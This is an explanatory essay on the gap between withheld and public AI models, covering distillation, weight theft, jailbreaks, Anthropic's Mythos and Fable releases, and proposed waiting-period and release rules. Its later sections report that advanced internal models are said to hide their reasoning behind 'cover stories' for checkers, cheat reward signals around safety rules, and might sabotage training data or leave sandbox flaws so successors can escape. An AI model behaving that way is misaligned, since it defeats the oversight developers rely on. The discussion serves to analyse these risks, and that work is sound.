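# Hidden gaps between withheld and public AI models: security, transparency and oversight

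## Withheld models, public models and the gap between them

A withheld AI model is one that its developer has trained and may use internally but has not offered to the general public. A public model is one that any customer can use, directly or through an app. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, have both kinds. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates described unreleased models far more powerful than anything either company sells. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them, a "research" version of Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

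Some delay between building a model and selling it is normal. Delaney and Acharya (2025) wrote in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini were each used internally for months before release, while the companies tested them for safety and refined them. The word "frontier" can obscure this delay because AI companies often use it for the best model they sell. More broadly, it means the highest level of AI capability that exists anywhere, released or not, which may belong to a model no customer has used.

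### From training to release

Training a model means adjusting its weights, the many numbers that turn an input into an output, until the outputs are good enough. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines. Some developers publish their weights, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish those of their leading models. Customers send questions to computers that the company controls and receive only the answers.

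OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, launched on 3 September 2026, is a convenient example of this path. Outsiders can observe almost nothing while a company trains a model. Developers keep even the start of training secret. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists early knowledge of a new training run among the things a competitor could exploit.

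Testing comes next, though in practice it overlaps with training. Staff measure what the model can do and how it misbehaves, and the company may let a few outsiders test it too. Developers describe a model's abilities, tests and risks in a document called a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from two outside testers, the UK government's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. The card is dated the day of the launch, so these testers had access to Astra before the public did, and everyone else learned of their findings on launch day.

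Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, often starts before training has finished. Anthropic says it gave its staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during late-stage training and that more of them adopted the model over time (quoted in Pistillo, 2025, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*). OpenAI said in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. At this stage, outsiders depend on published proofs, leaks, employees who talk to reporters, or accidents to learn about a model. Mills attributes some of the industry's most serious safety incidents of 2026, including a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face, to unreleased models.

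The public learned Astra's name shortly before its release. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) links to a TechCrunch report, published two days before the launch, about a forthcoming model that was very good at breaking into computer systems. OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organisations, then over the following days to paying ChatGPT users and developers who build on its models. From then on, anyone willing to pay could set Astra problems, score its answers and try to break its safeguards, but they could not inspect its weights or try the versions that staff had used earlier.

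OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2, 75 days after Astra. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has its own section on internal deployment, so OpenAI's staff were very probably using GPT-6.2 for part of the time that Astra was the company's best public model.

The length of the internal stage varies considerably. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in 2023. It finished Voice Engine, a speech system, in late 2022 and made it available in early 2024. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) describe both cases in *AI Behind Closed Doors* and stress how little public evidence there is on the subject. Some models may never be released. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people and interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Of the 25, 17 expected companies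 or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Twenty gave a clear view on what companies would do with models able to speed up AI research itself; half of those expected such models to stay internal and a fifth expected public release. These are predictions from a small group.

Writers on the subject use "internal deployment" in two senses, and the difference affects which models a rule would cover. Stix and colleagues confine it to systems available only to the organisation that developed them. Charnock and colleagues think this is too narrow. They define an internally deployed model by its work, which may be AI research, generating training data, testing other models, or maintaining the systems on which the company trains and runs its models, even if the model is also on sale. Astra stopped being internally deployed in September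 2026 under the narrower definition, but may have remained so under the broader one.

### How a public model can be weaker than its source

A company can withhold its best model and sell a derivative, which is a smaller, weaker or more restricted model made from a stronger one. Developers usually make smaller derivatives by distillation, which means training a second model on a strong model's answers to many prompts until it gives similar answers. The second model is cheaper to run and gains much of the first one's skill, but seldom all of it. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues expected companies to hold back their base model and distil it into cheaper ones for customers, partly because running the large model for the public is uneconomical.

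That researcher's second reason was that a rival can distil the model too. Distillation requires only the model's answers, which any paying customer can collect. Securing the weights therefore does not fully protect a model that is on sale.

Outsiders often can't tell whether one model is derived from another. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as a more efficient one for everyday work. Sol costs a quarter as much as Astra per token, the unit of text by which companies bill, but the price difference doesn't show whether Sol was distilled from Astra or trained separately. OpenAI was more forthcoming about earlier products, describing its "mini" and "nano" models as smaller, faster variants of the flagship. Charnock and colleagues want developers to routinely disclose how their models are related, because this helps outsiders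 infer what safety training a withheld model has probably had.

Two copies of the same weights can also perform differently, because a model does better on many problems when it spends more computing time on each answer. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, had Astra draw a pelican riding a bicycle at three effort settings. The drawing cost about 12 cents at the lowest setting and 89 cents at the highest. The drawings differ mainly in their detail, though a pelican is a poor test of how much the extra computing helps. The developer decides which settings to offer customers and is not obliged to keep to them on its own machines. A company could therefore truthfully say that the public has its best model and still get results from it that no customer can.

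Developers also restrict public models by training them to decline certain requests and by adding separate programs, called classifiers, that read requests or answers and block some of them. For research, companies also keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with whatever the user asks. The public model still has the restricted ability, so a user who finds the right wording may get past these restrictions, whereas no wording can produce an ability that a smaller model never acquired. Public systems may also lack tools that staff can give to an internal one, such as access to the company's code and computing clusters. Stix and colleagues raised this as a possibility in April 2025 but said there was no public evidence of what access internal systems had.

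Finally, the public model may come from an earlier stage of training. A company can freeze a copy, prepare it for sale and go on training the original. The withheld model can also be the earlier one, so it is not always stronger. For example, the snapshots of Opus 4.6 that Anthropic's staff tried were less finished than the product customers later bought.

### Three kinds of hiding

A model is most completely hidden when outsiders do not know it exists. An Anthropic employee later said that in May 2022 the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched at the end of that November. Anyone judging the state of AI from public products that summer would have missed this model. Such secrecy sometimes ends by accident. Delaney and Acharya recount that in July 2025 a staff member of the US Department of Government Efficiency leaked access to at least 52 internal models belonging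 to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

In other cases outsiders know that a model exists but have little idea what it can do. The people who spoke to Mills described models "far more powerful" than the public ones, but outsiders cannot tell from that description how a model scores on any test, or whether it is stronger at everything or mainly at mathematics and programming.

Developers sometimes describe the abilities of models that nobody outside the company can test. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, with release still months away. Anthropic published detailed benchmark results for its Mythos model before releasing it. Sometimes outsiders can also check a model's output. Mathematicians can check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis line by line, regardless of who or what produced it, and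 the proof is conclusive evidence that the model can do at least this much. But they would need access to the model to find out how often it fails, how much computing time it used and how it behaves on other kinds of task.

Whether a model counts as withheld depends on who counts as an outsider. A government institute may have tested a model that the public has never heard of. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed generally used "internal" to mean that a company withheld a model from public or commercial release, but not necessarily from government agencies.

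### Calendar lag and capability gap

People often confuse two measures of the distance between withheld and public models. Calendar lag is the time between when a company first has a capability internally and when a public model has it. The capability gap is the difference between what the best withheld model and the best public model can do at a given time.

The speed of progress connects the lag between withheld and public models to the gap in their ability. If C(t) is the ability of a company's best model at time t, and the public gets the same ability after a lag L, then the public has C(t − L) at time t. The gap is C(t) − C(t − L), roughly the rate of progress multiplied by the lag. Patel (2026) concludes in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that if progress speeds up, the same lag produces a wider gap.

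A measure of ability that Delaney and Acharya cite makes this concrete. The research organisation METR estimates the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI agent completes about half the time, and in 2025 it found that this length was doubling roughly every seven months. At that pace a six-month lag leaves the withheld model able to handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as the public one can. Were the doubling time to fall to three months, the same six-month lag would mean tasks four times as long. (These figures only illustrate the arithmetic; how large the real gap is, and how anyone could know, is a harder matter.)

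The formula assumes that the company releases the full model. If it releases a derivative, the lag continues after release day, because the public still lacks whatever abilities the derivative lost. The lag can also differ between abilities. A company might sell access to its model's best mathematical skills within weeks but block the model's best hacking skills permanently.

### Three positions

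According to Mills, people at Anthropic, OpenAI and in the wider research community have debated whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally. Under this approach, the public could still benefit from products for business, science or mathematics that do not provide the model itself.

Patel takes the opposite view and would require companies to release a model before putting it to its most consequential use, helping to build the next one. The concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then do the same. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed barring companies from using a new model for AI research for 60 to 90 days after training, and Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version, as Gould and Bostock (2026) note in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. Patel would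 also require the model to have been in public use for at least 90 days. Companies could still take time to add safeguards before release, and the public version could refuse to do advanced AI research.

A third group would let companies withhold a model as long as outsiders can inspect it. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report on the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of the models they deploy internally, giving summaries to the public and sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants a law to provide for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee.

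People who hold these views disagree about facts as well as policy. They differ over how large the capability gap is and how much scientists and the public can learn about the strongest models by studying weaker ones. They also differ over what governments already know, what companies should have to tell them, and whether a model is safe just because it is withheld. On that last question, an Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." People also disagree about whether a company that conceals its progress gives competitors less reason to hurry or leads them to assume the worst and hurry more.

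## The case for keeping the strongest model sealed

A company that seals a model runs it only on machines it controls, lets only its own staff question it, and sells either a weaker derivative or finished products made with the model's help. If this proves too cautious, the company can still release the model later, whereas much of the damage from a mistaken release is permanent. A company can withdraw a model from sale within hours, as Anthropic did in June 2026, but it can't take back weights that a thief has copied or answers that a rival has collected. Sealing helps more against some threats than others.

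### Theft of the weights

Theft is the worst case because it removes the other protections too. A thief with the weights can train away the model's refusals and run it without the classifiers. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes weights as valuable targets for attackers, including well-resourced states. Delaney and Acharya expect dangerous abilities in hacking and bioweapon design to appear first in unreleased models, which would make those models the ones such attackers most want.

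To serve the public, a company needs copies of the weights in many data centres, some of which belong to other firms. Customers can reach Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, through Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, distinguishes between Claude models on Google Cloud that Anthropic manages and ones that Google manages. Each additional site adds staff, contractors and software that an attacker might get in through.

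If each site has a 1% chance of a successful theft in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of losing the weights is about 3% with three sites and about 26% with thirty. The real risks aren't independent, because sites share software and one flaw may expose many of them at once, but a company with fewer sites still has less to defend. A company that keeps its model sealed also doesn't need to accept requests from strangers on those machines. It can cut them off from the internet or cap the data that leaves them, which slows a thief considerably because a large model's weights take up so much space.

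These advantages shrink as the company uses the model more. If thousands of employees and automated agents rely on it for programming and research, the company must run it on many machines connected to most of its other systems. A strict seal makes the model less useful to the company.

### Copying through the public service

Sealing is most effective against distillation, because a sealed model gives rivals almost no answers to train on. Competitors can still train on finished products the company publishes, such as a few hundred proofs, but distillation on the scale that worries the US government takes far more examples.

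In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, over millions of requests since at least late 2024. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers, and sent requests through cloud providers, resellers and grey-market proxies known as "transfer stations". They used several routes so that no single provider would notice the campaign, and switched automatically when one was blocked. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew.

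The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique but object to Chinese companies using it at industrial scale and in breach of the American companies' terms. They call it the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and conclude that it makes developing a frontier model significantly quicker and cheaper. They may overrate it, and if the Chinese companies owe most of their progress to their own research, sealing the strongest model would slow them less than the agencies imply.

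Sealing only the strongest model wouldn't end distillation either, because rivals could still copy the derivative, but it would limit what they could learn. A company can try for a similar effect without sealing anything. When Anthropic released Fable 5, the first version of Fable, in June, it added a classifier that looks for distillation and passes suspicious requests to a weaker model. But a single distillation request may look just like a customer's ordinary question, so the classifier has to find a pattern across many requests, and the Chinese companies' methods, as the agencies describe them, break up that pattern.

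### Misuse by customers

Some customers will try to get a public model to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. They look for "jailbreaks", unusual ways of asking that get past a model's refusals and classifiers. Anthropic concedes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

Anthropic deliberately blocks more than it needs to. Fable's classifiers stop clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones and many that are probably harmless, such as some routine debugging. A minor jailbreak therefore usually unlocks only requests that are ambiguous or probably harmless. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Before Fable 5 launched, outside testers Anthropic had invited spent more than 1,000 hours attacking it without finding a universal jailbreak,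 though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

A supporter of sealing can accept all of this and still object to the release. A public service gives attackers as many attempts as they can pay for, over months or years, and 1,000 hours is a small sample of that. For most kinds of misuse, a company can fix a jailbreak after discovering it, but that isn't good enough if one success could help somebody start a pandemic. Outsiders can't send requests to a sealed model. A company that admits only vetted organisations gets part of this benefit, since it knows who its users are and has far fewer of them to watch.

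Sealing a model has a large drawback, however. Anthropic reported in its launch announcement for Fable 5 that the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. If the company had sealed the model instead, it would also have denied Fable to customers in the other sessions, which made up more than 95% of the total.

### What sealing leaves exposed

A company can limit how many people have access to a sealed model, but someone has to run it, and that person could make a mistake or betray the company. An employee might copy the weights, sell a password, or take the training methods to a competitor.

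Attackers can also get in through suppliers. AI companies depend on outside firms for chips, buildings, software and contract staff, and an attacker who breaks into one of these firms may be able to use its trusted access to enter the AI company. Business partners and official users can expose a model too, as happened when a government employee leaked access to xAI's models.

Sealing may even make theft more tempting. RogerDearnaley, commenting on the forum LessWrong under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), argues that protecting weights from China becomes more important as distillation gets harder, because a rival that can no longer copy a model's answers has more reason to steal the model. On this argument, a company that seals its best model has to spend more on guarding it. Sealing also doesn't protect anyone from what the model itself does,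 as the hack of Hugging Face showed.

### Mythos and Fable

The main real-world example is Anthropic's handling of its Mythos and Fable models in 2026. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, but did not put it on general sale. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't know about. The company feared that attackers would use the same skill, so it offered the model only to selected organisations through its *Project Glasswing*, a programme to let them repair critical software first. Anthropic also published a 244-page account of the model's abilities and risks, the first time it had done so for a model it wasn't selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* (2026).

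Nine weeks later Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to the Glasswing organisations. Both use the same underlying model. Fable's classifiers route questions on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic switches some of these safeguards off in Mythos. On tasks where the classifiers seldom interfere, the two perform almost identically. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by AI agents, the November versions scored 74.6% (Fable) and 75.3% (Mythos).

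| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | Glasswing's launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and over 40 other organisations |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Any customer |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Organisations that already had Mythos Preview |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No customers, after a US government order |
| By 30 June | Mythos 5 | A set of US organisations, with government approval |
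| 1 July | Fable 5 | Any customer |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Any customer |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 | Organisations that apply and pass checks, for work in cybersecurity or the life sciences |

Anthropic changed its opinion of its safeguards between April and June. At first it considered no existing safeguards sufficient, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In the month before the June launch, it moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on the problem. It then judged the new classifiers strong enough.

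Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Three days after the launch, the US government responded with export controls that barred all foreign nationals from both models, even those who worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

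This episode supports sealing less than it first seems to. Outsiders got past the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever built almost at once, but when Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. The researchers had reached the outer margin of the safeguards and had not unlocked the abilities that set Mythos apart. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, though it says testers at the US Department of Commerce also found the safeguards extremely strong. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless programming requests more often.

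Mythos Preview was only partly sealed. The restrictions helped a good deal against distillation and misuse, because Anthropic knew every organisation that had access. They helped less against theft, because from the first day customers could reach the model through three outside cloud companies, including AWS, which advertised it in *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). The release of Fable then put the same kind of model on public sale. The case is therefore decent evidence that a company can use a short delay to repair software and build safeguards, but it provides little evidence about keeping a model sealed permanently.

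### The debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI

By November, some employees wanted to keep their companies' strongest internal models sealed for longer. Many no longer believed the companies could release them safely, according to the people who spoke to Mills for Axios. They worried less about thieves and criminals than about whether they could control the models. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Stronger models find more ways to score well by cheating, including some that get around safety rules.

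Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch this. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes leave out their reasoning or write a "cover story" for the people checking. If that is right, a company can't be confident that its pre-release tests show how a model will behave after release, and it has good reason not to give that model to millions of people.

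The same worry also counts against sealing. A model that deceives its testers is deceiving the staff who would keep using it every day, which supports the Anthropic spokesperson's warning about internal models. Some insiders go further and conclude that companies should stop training new models altogether. Others think researchers can solve the problem. Mills doesn't report how many people hold each view, and the sources are anonymous, so the article is better evidence that insiders disagree than of which view is more common. Several employees feared that executives would put profit first. OpenAI said only that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

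On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the pause would last "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", which he said had fallen short of the standard such models need. The company had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

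Anthropic also delayed its next training run. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data, was due to begin in November but will now start in January at the earliest. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve the security of its weights and the alignment of the model, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident prompted the delay, and that the company may extend it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

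The training delay suggests that keeping a model sealed isn't enough. Anthropic decided that its security wasn't good enough to begin training its next model, even though that model would have spent its first months inside the company anyway. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the delay slowed Anthropic down. One LessWrong commenter, Archimedes, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway.

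### Who should decide

Anthropic made all of these decisions itself, judging by standards it had set. Karpf (2026) objects to this arrangement in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a reply to a September 2026 essay in which Amodei called for slower AI development. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine. But Anthropic was ahead of its competitors at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Amodei wasn't worried enough to postpone the sale. Karpf thinks that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company would revise them if they got in its way.

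Karpf argues that voluntary monitoring doesn't solve the problem. Supervisors inside banks have power because the government puts them there and can impose enormous fines. Monitors who depend on the company's goodwill will either want jobs there or be outmatched by its staff. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

Karpf was writing about the pace of development, but the objection is stronger when applied to withholding models. The public can test a released model but not a company's claim that a model is too dangerous to release. The company might have other reasons for withholding it, since the model may be too expensive to run for customers or worth more as a private advantage. Choosing who gets early access also gives the company power. Some of the world's largest companies had Mythos Preview two months before a small firm could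 buy Fable.

The best reply is to agree with Karpf about who should decide and point out that this doesn't settle where the model should be kept. A government can require a company to seal a model just as it can require a bank to hold reserves. Anthropic argues for a public authority that can block the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, with safeguards against abuse of that power. Amodei also wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with every regulation. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, which is otherwise quite critical. While no such law exists, a company that withholds a model at least makes a decision that a later authority can reverse.

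Governments have already taken part in some of these decisions. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, the US government suspended Fable and Mythos and also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, a model that predates Astra, to vetted partners. The order against Anthropic showed that this power can work badly without clear rules, because it shut out every customer over a technique that exposed nothing new. Anthropic later called for a transparent process, written into law and applied equally to all frontier developers.

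This reply works well when a company wants to release a model and perhaps shouldn't. It is much weaker when a company withholds a model for its own advantage, because the power to block deployment can't be used to force a release. To question the company's choice, a regulator would first have to know that the model existed and what it could do.

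## The case for releasing a model before using it to build the next

A government that can't force a company to release a model can still make release a condition of something the company wants more. Patel's rule, proposed on 2 December 2026, does this by requiring 90 days of public use before a model can help build its successor. It amends the waiting period that Amodei suggested two days earlier.

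### The waiting period

Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a matter of degree. At the mild end, AI companies have for years used models to write code that filters training data or to run calculations more efficiently on their chips. At the other end is "full RSI", in which no human takes part or understands what is happening. Amodei thinks this may soon be possible and that no company should do it. The waiting period is a way to separate the two. It would apply only to significantly more capable models, and a government agency could substantially extend the initial 60 to 90 days.

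Anthropic's own 14-day wait applies to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Staff may still use the model for safety and security work (Parekh, 2026, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the difference between 14 and 60 days to the pressure on AI companies to keep up with competitors and satisfy investors. Anthropic may lengthen the wait later.

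Häggström finds the offer hopelessly inadequate. If Claude needs six more generations to reach the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it, six 14-day waits would delay that point by 84 days. Häggström also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors have to do the same.

Researchers would keep working during a wait with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. The sum of 84 days leaves out this progress. Gould and Bostock accounted for it with a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delay can exceed one wait because the rule applies to each new model, and a late model also delays its successor.

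*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's own estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The group estimates that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay slows progress by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland favors waiting periods but wants longer ones.

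### Patel's argument

Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, had argued a week before Patel that companies should use only publicly released models for their internal research. Patel combined that idea with Amodei's clock and would apply the result to the whole industry. The argument has three premises:

1. Helping to build a successor is the most dangerous thing a model can do. If a company doesn't trust a model enough to release it, it shouldn't trust the model with this work either.
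2. The problems a company has to solve before releasing a model are a subset of those it has to solve before letting the model build its successor. A company that is ready for the second step has therefore already done the work for the first.
3. If companies simply follow their incentives, they will stop releasing anything close to their best models, and the gap between internal and public models will grow.

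The first two premises are meant to show that the rule would be a small burden on a careful company, and the third that companies won't follow it unprompted. Patel likens a company that withholds a model for safety but uses it for AI research to someone who thinks their pit bull is too dangerous for the park but leaves it at home with the baby. The fear is that a group of AI agents in the company's data centre could tamper with later models' training data. They could also leave weaknesses in the sandboxes, the sealed-off environments where companies test models, so that the next generation could escape.

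Patel would allow time for safeguards before release and a public version that refuses to help with frontier AI research. Both are large allowances. The second is meant to stop foreign competitors from using the model for their own self-improvement while American companies wait.

### One model under three rules

Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March 2027, spends 60 days on safeguards and puts the model on sale on 30 April.

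| Rule | Clock starts | Model may help build its successor from |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14 days | 1 March | 15 March |
| 90 days after training, the longer of Amodei's initial figures | 1 March | 30 May |
| Patel's 90 days after release | 30 April | 29 July |

If the safeguards took another 60 days, the first two dates would stay the same and the third would move to 27 September. If the company never released the model, it could still use it for research from 15 March under the first rule or 30 May under the second, but it could never do so under Patel's.

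This rule gives companies a reason to keep their public models close to their best ones, but also a reason to rush testing, because each extra day of testing before release delays research with the new model by a day. Patel wants companies to take their time over safeguards, but a company in a close race would be tempted to declare them finished too soon. The rule would probably need a regulator who could block unsafe releases. Amodei wants the government to have that power. Lifland expects many disputed judgements but agrees, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks themselves.

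Anthropic paused general releases at the end of November. Under its own 14-day rule, the company could still use a newly trained model to build the next one after two weeks, even if its misuse classifiers still needed fixing. Patel's rule would require it to fix the classifiers, release the model and wait another 90 days first.

Patel gives the example that Anthropic should not have used Mythos for AI research unless Fable was also in public use. Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June 2026, so the 90 days would have ended on 7 September. According to a METR chart that Brinton reproduces, most Anthropic employees could use an early version of Mythos by late February, so the rule would have kept Mythos out of AI research for more than six months after that. A law would also have to set out how to count time when a model is off sale. The US government's order kept Fable from customers for 19 days, and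 if those days didn't count, the wait would have lasted until 26 September.

### Why companies might stop releasing their best models

Besides the effect of faster progress on the capability gap, Patel expects the calendar lag itself to lengthen, for several reasons.

Releasing a model is a lot of work. The company has to build classifiers and user interfaces, secure the service at each of its cloud partners, and deal with lawyers and publicity. It also has to train the model to do things that customers want but AI research doesn't require, such as making animated videos or designing slides. People who do this work aren't building the next model. In a race to superintelligence, a company may decide it can't spare them.

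Releases may also become unpopular. Patel guesses that AI is a year or two from doing some white-collar jobs from start to finish. Each new public model would then threaten the jobs of another group of workers, and companies might fear that the government would intervene. The same model attracts much less attention if the company uses it only for its own research.

Customers become less important to a company that expects to reach superintelligence first, because it stands to earn far more from that than from selling today's models a little longer. Patel cites a leaked letter in which the investment fund Situational Awareness estimated that Anthropic itself accounts for roughly a third of the world's Claude usage, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026. The fund also estimated that more than 70% of Anthropic's computing power goes to training, experiments and the company's own use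 of Claude. Patel concludes that AI companies like this are really recursive self-improvement companies that "happen to be serving users on the way".

The argument about the work of release is convincing, since a company can't avoid most of that work and its best engineers are scarce. The argument about customers is weaker, because the fund's figures suggest that Anthropic relies heavily on Claude, but not that it could manage without revenue from customers. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, so it now also has shareholders who expect sales to grow. A company that withholds its best model risks losing customers to one that doesn't, at least while the leading companies have similarly capable models.

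Past releases also don't show a clear trend towards longer lags. OpenAI kept GPT-4 internal for six months, while Anthropic's staff got an early Mythos about three and a half months before the public got Fable 5. Two cases from different companies can't establish whether lags are growing, and Anthropic's pause in November fits Patel's forecast better. But Anthropic said it paused because of misuse, which isn't one of these incentives.

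### Are the safeguards for release really a subset?

The second premise is false if taken literally. A public model has to withstand thousands of hostile users, some of whom will spend months looking for a jailbreak. Vetted employees mostly have no wish to build a biological weapon, and the company can monitor what they ask and dismiss anyone who tries. A model used only by such employees needs much less resistance to jailbreaks and no protections for children.

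A model's safety in public use is a poor guide to its safety in AI research, and vice versa. One model might honestly and competently do whatever its user wants and never refuse. It could be a fairly safe assistant for a small group of careful researchers, but if it were sold to the public, it would help anybody attack a hospital. This model is also a problem for the first premise, because it may be acceptable for AI research despite being too dangerous for the public. Another model might reliably refuse harmful requests from customers but hide flaws in the code used to train later models. It might be on sale for years without causing a scandal, but it would be disastrous as an AI researcher.

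Patel argues that if a company's monitors can't catch a model helping somebody make a bioweapon, nobody should trust them to catch rogue agents inside the data centre. But a company could be good at one and bad at the other. A misuse classifier looks for dangerous biology in a conversation, while a monitor inside the company may have to follow thousands of agents for weeks and spot sabotage that looks like ordinary programming.

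The premise holds up better where the same weakness would undermine both customer use and internal research. If the most advanced internal models do sometimes disguise their reasoning, as Mills's sources said, monitors that rely on that reasoning are unreliable in both settings. Jailbreaks can also matter inside a company. AI agents that work in teams send each other instructions, and a misbehaving agent could try to persuade the others to break their rules, much as a hostile customer would.

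AdamYedidia (2026), a LessWrong writer, restates the argument in *Dwarkesh on public model release* without the subset claim, saying that a company should take the lower-stakes risk with a model before the higher-stakes one. This version is more defensible, and it substantially changed AdamYedidia's mind in favour of releasing very powerful models. But it still depends on public release being the smaller risk, which isn't obvious for a model that could help a stranger start a pandemic. Someone who thinks recursive self-improvement could cause human extinction will probably accept that ranking anyway, while someone who thinks the company's own researchers can keep self-improvement under control probably won't.

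AdamYedidia is less convinced that an uneventful 90 days would be good evidence that a model is safe to build its successor. If a million independent sessions pass without a particular kind of misbehaviour, one can be 95% confident that it happens in fewer than about three sessions in a million. That is valuable evidence about what customers do, but much weaker evidence about AI research, particularly if the public version refuses to do any. Patel's second allowance therefore removes much of the evidence that would matter most. The calculation also assumes that somebody would notice the misbehaviour, which is doubtful if the model behaves well when it expects people to check.

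Public use would reveal failures that the company hadn't thought to test for, and Patel expects this to help researchers improve alignment. Embedded evaluators could provide some of the same benefit without a public release, but far fewer people would be testing the model.

### Copying by rivals

In the timeline above, a Chinese company could begin distilling the model on 30 April. American law wouldn't prevent it from using the copy for AI research as soon as it was ready, while the American company waited until 29 July to use the original.

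Patel's allowance for refusals only partly solves this. If the public version won't do frontier AI research, a rival can't use it directly for that work. But the rival can still collect millions of its answers about programming and mathematics and use them to train its own model, which needn't refuse anything. The copy would probably be weaker than the original and would take time to make, so the rival might get only a few weeks of use from it before the American company's wait ended.

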